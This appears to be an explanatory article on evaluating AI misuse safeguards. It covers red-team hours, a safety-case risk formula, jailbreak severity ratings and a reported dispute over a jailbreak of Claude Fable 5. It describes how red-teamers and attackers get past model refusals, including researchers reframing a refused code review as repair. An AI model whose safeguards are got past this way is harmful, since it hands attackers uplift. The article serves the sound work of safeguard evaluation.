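AISI's *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation* (February 2025) gives developers a five-step process for the second kind of argument. A developer first states which attackers and which harms the safeguards must stop. It then describes the safeguards, tests them, plans how to keep testing after release, and explains why the evidence is good enough.

The first step is easy to skip, but it matters because the same seven hours can be reassuring about one attacker and irrelevant to another. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, and their purpose was fairly narrow. The company's policy at the time called for them once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A separate, higher threshold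 covered substantial help to state weapons programmes. ASL-3 also included measures against theft of the model's weights, but their scope excluded states that target the company specifically.

The ASL-3 deployment safeguards weren't meant to stop states or hacking, so the success of the Chinese state hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 isn't evidence that ASL-3 failed at its task. It does show that Claude was open to misuse.

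### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies AISI's process to an imaginary developer. Some of the co-authors, including Davies, work at AISI. The attacker in their example is a novice in the relevant field who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, $30,000 would buy 200 hours of a jailbreaking expert's time, so the attacker's main difficulty would be finding an expert willing to help.

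Specialists first write a set of requests covering what such a person would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots how many requests each red-teamer has gotten answered against the hours they have spent. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, based on how helpful it is compared with the answer the model would give without safeguards.

This curve is more informative than a single time to jailbreak. A red-teamer who gets no answers for seven hours and then gets all of them has found a universal jailbreak, while one who gets an answer an hour has to keep working for each.

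The developer doesn't enforce account bans during the test because they would interrupt it. Instead, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds the hours it would take to replace it to their total. A separate team estimates those hours by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods, which the team can't try.

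The developer next estimates the annual harm in a world without the AI model and in a world with the safeguarded model. The formula is the same for both:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. An attacker who spends time *t* succeeds with probability *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. Subtracting the first world's *R* from the second's gives the risk that the model adds.

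The red-team results affect only *p*(*t*). Suppose an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and needs answers to *r* requests to reach a given chance of success. That takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them, where *E*(*r*) is the number of days needed to get past the safeguards for all *r* requests.

For example, a project that needs 300 answers at five a day takes 60 days without safeguards. If each request takes an hour of jailbreaking, the attacker needs another 300 hours, or 37.5 eight-hour days, and the project takes 97.5 days. Anyone willing to spend 60 days but not 97.5 would no longer finish. But if the attacker can find a universal jailbreak in seven hours, the safeguards add less than one day, and nearly everyone who would have finished without them still does.

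In this model, a seven-hour barrier offers almost no protection against a patient attacker who is as good at jailbreaking as AISI's expert. Any protection comes from the attacker's lack of skill. A novice who needed 700 hours, the slower of the two guesses used earlier, would lose 87.5 working days.

The model may understate the effect of short barriers, though, because its attackers have a fixed amount of time and stop only when it runs out. A real person doesn't know whether a jailbreak exists, so someone who had planned to spend two months on a project might give up after an afternoon of failed attempts.

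Finally, the developer compares the added risk with a threshold it set in advance, such as a number of expected deaths per year. If the risk is higher, the developer doesn't release the model. After release, red-teamers keep looking for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

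Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month would be soon enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still had long projects to finish. That delay depends on the settings and the type of harm. An attack that takes a few days could be over long before the month was up, a problem the researchers leave open. They also say this kind of safety case is hard to make where a few answers are enough to do serious harm.

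### An example with 100 attackers

A much simpler calculation shows where most of the uncertainty lies. Suppose 100 people a year want to misuse a model, and 90 of them persist if the barrier takes ten minutes to get past, but only 20 if it takes seven hours. Suppose also that getting past it raises a person's chance of success by two percentage points, and that each success does $10 million of damage.

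With the ten-minute barrier, the model adds an average of 1.8 successes a year (90 × 0.02), or $18 million of damage. With the seven-hour barrier, it adds 0.4 successes, or $4 million. If the developer's threshold is $5 million, the model stays below it only with the seven-hour barrier.

If someone then publishes a working jailbreak, others no longer have to do the seven hours of work. The number who get past the safeguards returns to 90, and the expected damage returns to $18 million a year for as long as the jailbreak works. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

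| Assumption | Attackers who get past | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-hour barrier | 20 | $4 million |
| The jailbreak is public for one month | 26 | $5.2 million |
| The jailbreak is public all year | 90 | $18 million |
| 60 people persist for seven hours, not 20 | 60 | $12 million |
| 5 people persist for seven hours, not 20 | 5 | $1 million |
| The model adds four points to the chance of success, not two | 20 | $8 million |
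| The model adds one point, not two | 20 | $2 million |

The most important assumption in this example is that every attacker has to find their own jailbreak. If a public jailbreak worked all year, the damage would be 4.5 times as high. The total would pass the $5 million threshold if the jailbreak worked for more than about 26 days of the year, assuming attackers start at a steady rate. A developer might therefore reduce the risk more by patching a public jailbreak a week sooner than by making the original search take an hour longer.

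The next figure to consider is the number of people who persist, because an error in it changes the estimated share of damage that the barrier prevents. By contrast, even if the estimate of damage per success is wrong by a factor of ten, the seven-hour barrier would still prevent 78% of the damage, because the error would affect both barriers equally.

It also changes the value of further improvement. Suppose the developer doubles the barrier to 14 hours. If the 20 people who lasted seven hours were losing interest, perhaps 10 would last for 14, and the damage would fall by half. If they were determined, 19 might last, and the damage would fall by only 5%. The red-team result would be 14 hours in both cases.

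There is very little data on how long real attackers persist. Clymer and colleagues would ask threat experts for their judgement. Records of banned accounts leave out people who gave up early, as the last section explained. A developer could check its logs to see how many people are still sending blocked requests after an hour, a day or a week. But it would have trouble telling attackers from curious users, and it couldn't see who had moved to another company's model.

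### Rating one jailbreak

A safety case covers a whole deployment, so developers need a quicker way to decide how serious a single reported jailbreak is. The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, open for comment until 21 December 2026, is meant to provide this for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Tom's Hardware compares it to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities.

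The framework gives a jailbreak four scores from zero to three. Two measure how serious it is and two measure how likely attackers are to use it.

| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Close to what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
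| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it by hand | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The four scores add up to a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling on the result. Without the ceiling, a public, easy and versatile jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could score nine points out of twelve. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to help knock a website offline adds little to the threat, however easy it is to use, if the attacker can already buy the same service on a black market.

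A scoring system without such a limit can produce odd results. A worked example in 0DIN's scoring guide gives a jailbreak 6.95 out of 10, and the score would be the same whether or not an attacker could have found the same answers in a textbook.

Two of the scores in the Forum's rating measure labour. Ease of discovery covers finding the jailbreak, which one person does once, and ease of deployment covers the work every user has to do. Publishing a jailbreak can raise the discovery score from zero to three without changing the other scores, much like the jump from 20 attackers to 90 in the example.

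The scale is too coarse to show how large that jump is. It is also the same for attackers of all skill levels, although the same jailbreak might take an expert an hour to use and a novice a month. Adding the scores makes three points for discovery count as much as three for scope, however many attackers are involved.

Anthropic published a similar draft in July, with five severity levels, each several times worse than the one below. Scoring stops if the capability gain is zero. The gain is smaller if an expert has to pick the good answers out of many wrong ones, because the attacker then needs much of the expertise that the model was supposed to provide. Assessors can raise the final level, for instance when a weakness will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it.

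### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

The Forum published its draft after a dispute that showed how badly companies and governments needed a shared scale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of approved organisations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable would pass certain queries, including some about hacking and biology, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

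TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that more than 1,000 hours of red-teaming and bug bounties before the release produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic puts the total at thousands of hours, including work by the US government, UK AISI and private testers.

A researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have jailbroken the model and obtained harmful material about hacking and chemistry. Anthropic replied that his examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026).

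The US government acted on a different report, by researchers at Amazon. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, which collects reporting by several American outlets, says Amazon warned senior officials on Thursday, two days after the release.

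Accounts of the next day differ. Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told *Fortune* that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove the model, with no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the 90-minute deadline came after a day of talks in which officials had not explained how seriously they took the problem.

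On 12 June, Anthropic received an order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company then shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls for such a purpose.

The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable came back the next day with the new classifier described earlier. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to some future models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide computing power for government tests.

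### Three readings of the same report

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, gave the government's side in The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". He also said that Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that he found it hard to see how a jailbreak of such a model could not be serious.

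Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. According to Financial Express, Semafor reported that the government suspected this. The basis for the suspicion isn't public. Anthropic disputed the suspicion and said officials had never raised it with the company.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling a model over a jailbreak like this would set a standard that would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Its later tests of eight other models supported its claim that they could find the flaws.

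Some critics went further and denied that there had been a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. According to the account quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought this should never have led to export controls.

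In *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, thezvi reported that the commentator Dean Ball called the order "cartoonish". But thezvi also thought that the White House needs the power to take such a model offline if it has a good reason, and that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable when officials asked.

The technical evidence favours Anthropic and its critics. Repairing code is one of the main uses of these models, and a capability that eight other models share can't be a danger specific to Mythos. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, but Moussouris's account agrees with it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the department that issued the order, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

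The government's worry was still reasonable at the start. On Thursday, officials knew that a major company had got past the safeguards of an exceptionally capable model within days, and they couldn't yet know how much more the method could make the model do. But they could have learned a lot by running the same prompts on GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, which could have taken only a few hours.

### What a rating would have said

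There was no shared framework in June, so the table applies the Forum's later scale to the two sides' accounts. The scores are only rough judgements.

| Score | Anthropic's and Moussouris's account | The government's fear |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| Capability scope | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 |

The two sides disagreed mostly about uplift and scope. Both could accept that the method was fairly easy to find, since it began with an ordinary request. Anthropic's account would have given capability gain a score of zero, which would have kept the overall rating at the bottom of the scale, and the report would have gone to the engineers as a routine fix. The rating would have been high enough to justify urgent action under the government's account.

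Effort alone would have been a poor guide to the threat. Amazon's researchers had found their method by the third day after the release, which makes Fable look weak. Almost seven weeks later, FAR.AI published the results of a search and put the price of a universal jailbreak above $14,200, which makes Fable look very strong. Neither figure shows whether an attacker would have gained anything from Amazon's method.

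Officials using a framework would still have had to find the missing facts, but they would have known to check whether weaker models could do the same thing and whether the method worked on more dangerous tasks. Who did the scoring would also matter. Anthropic wrote its draft just after the dispute, and its rule that scoring ends when the gain is zero happens to clear the company in that case. The rule is sensible anyway, but a developer shouldn't be the only judge of how much its own model adds.

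### Can red-teamers stand in for attackers?

A common objection to using effort as a measure of risk is that testers differ from attackers in skills, motives and information. Testers also get paid whether or not they succeed, and they don't risk arrest.

Clymer and colleagues try to make sure that any error overstates the risk, rather than trying to make the testers typical. The developer in their paper hires skilled jailbreakers, pays them a bonus for success, drops those who do much worse than the others, and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company. The testers can use anything a novice could, including money to buy jailbreaks. They can also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs answers in the order the project requires. If these testers need 100 hours, a typical novice should need at least as long.

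This is a good answer for lone novices, but not for all attackers. The safety case assumes that the model could help only novices cause harm above the threshold. A group with its own trainers, like the Boko Haram factions, might be as skilled as the red team. Even if the average tester is better than the average novice, a model with hundreds of millions of users may attract a few people who are better than any tester.

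Caution can also inflate the estimate. If a developer makes five separate assumptions that each double the estimated risk to be safe, the final estimate will be 32 times too high. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations like this could "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit.

### Hours that go out of date

Another objection is that a jailbreak time applies only to the version tested. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic added a new classifier in June that blocked more requests about code. A later update, described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, let through many more harmless requests about biology. A time measured at launch might be too low for hacking by July and, if the later update also made jailbreaking easier, too high for biology.

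Attackers' knowledge also changes, even when the model stays the same. The safety case addresses both problems through constant retesting and the one-month deadline, so no release relies on an old result for long. But that requires a permanent red team, which is expensive. A cheaper precaution is to publish each measured jailbreak time with the test date, the exact configuration and the testers' level of access.

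Retesting helps only if the developer can respond before the harm is done. In the simulation, the developer had three months to respond. But the criminals who attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days would have finished before a monthly review began.

### Training for the test

Once the hours needed to jailbreak a model become a target, its developer can train it to resist the attacks that testers are known to use. The measured time then rises, but other attacks work as easily as before.

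The hypothetical developer in the safety case therefore doesn't train on the red team's attacks, except to patch jailbreaks during the test, because it would also patch them after release. In the example, it patches every 24 hours or after every three answers a red-teamer obtains, whichever comes first. Experts think a novice could use at most three answers in a day. If the developer patched only once a day, a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could collect every answer in one afternoon, before the next patch.

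When jailbreaks are rare, such a test may contain too few of them to show whether patching works. The developer can then make several variations of a successful jailbreak and give each to a different red-teamer to better estimate how often the patches work.

Outside testers can also keep their attacks secret from the developer until the test is over, though this is still uncommon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests. Gray Swan, which runs the tracker, says it funds its own public evaluations and controls what it publishes. It found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A developer that had trained only for short tests could easily miss this.
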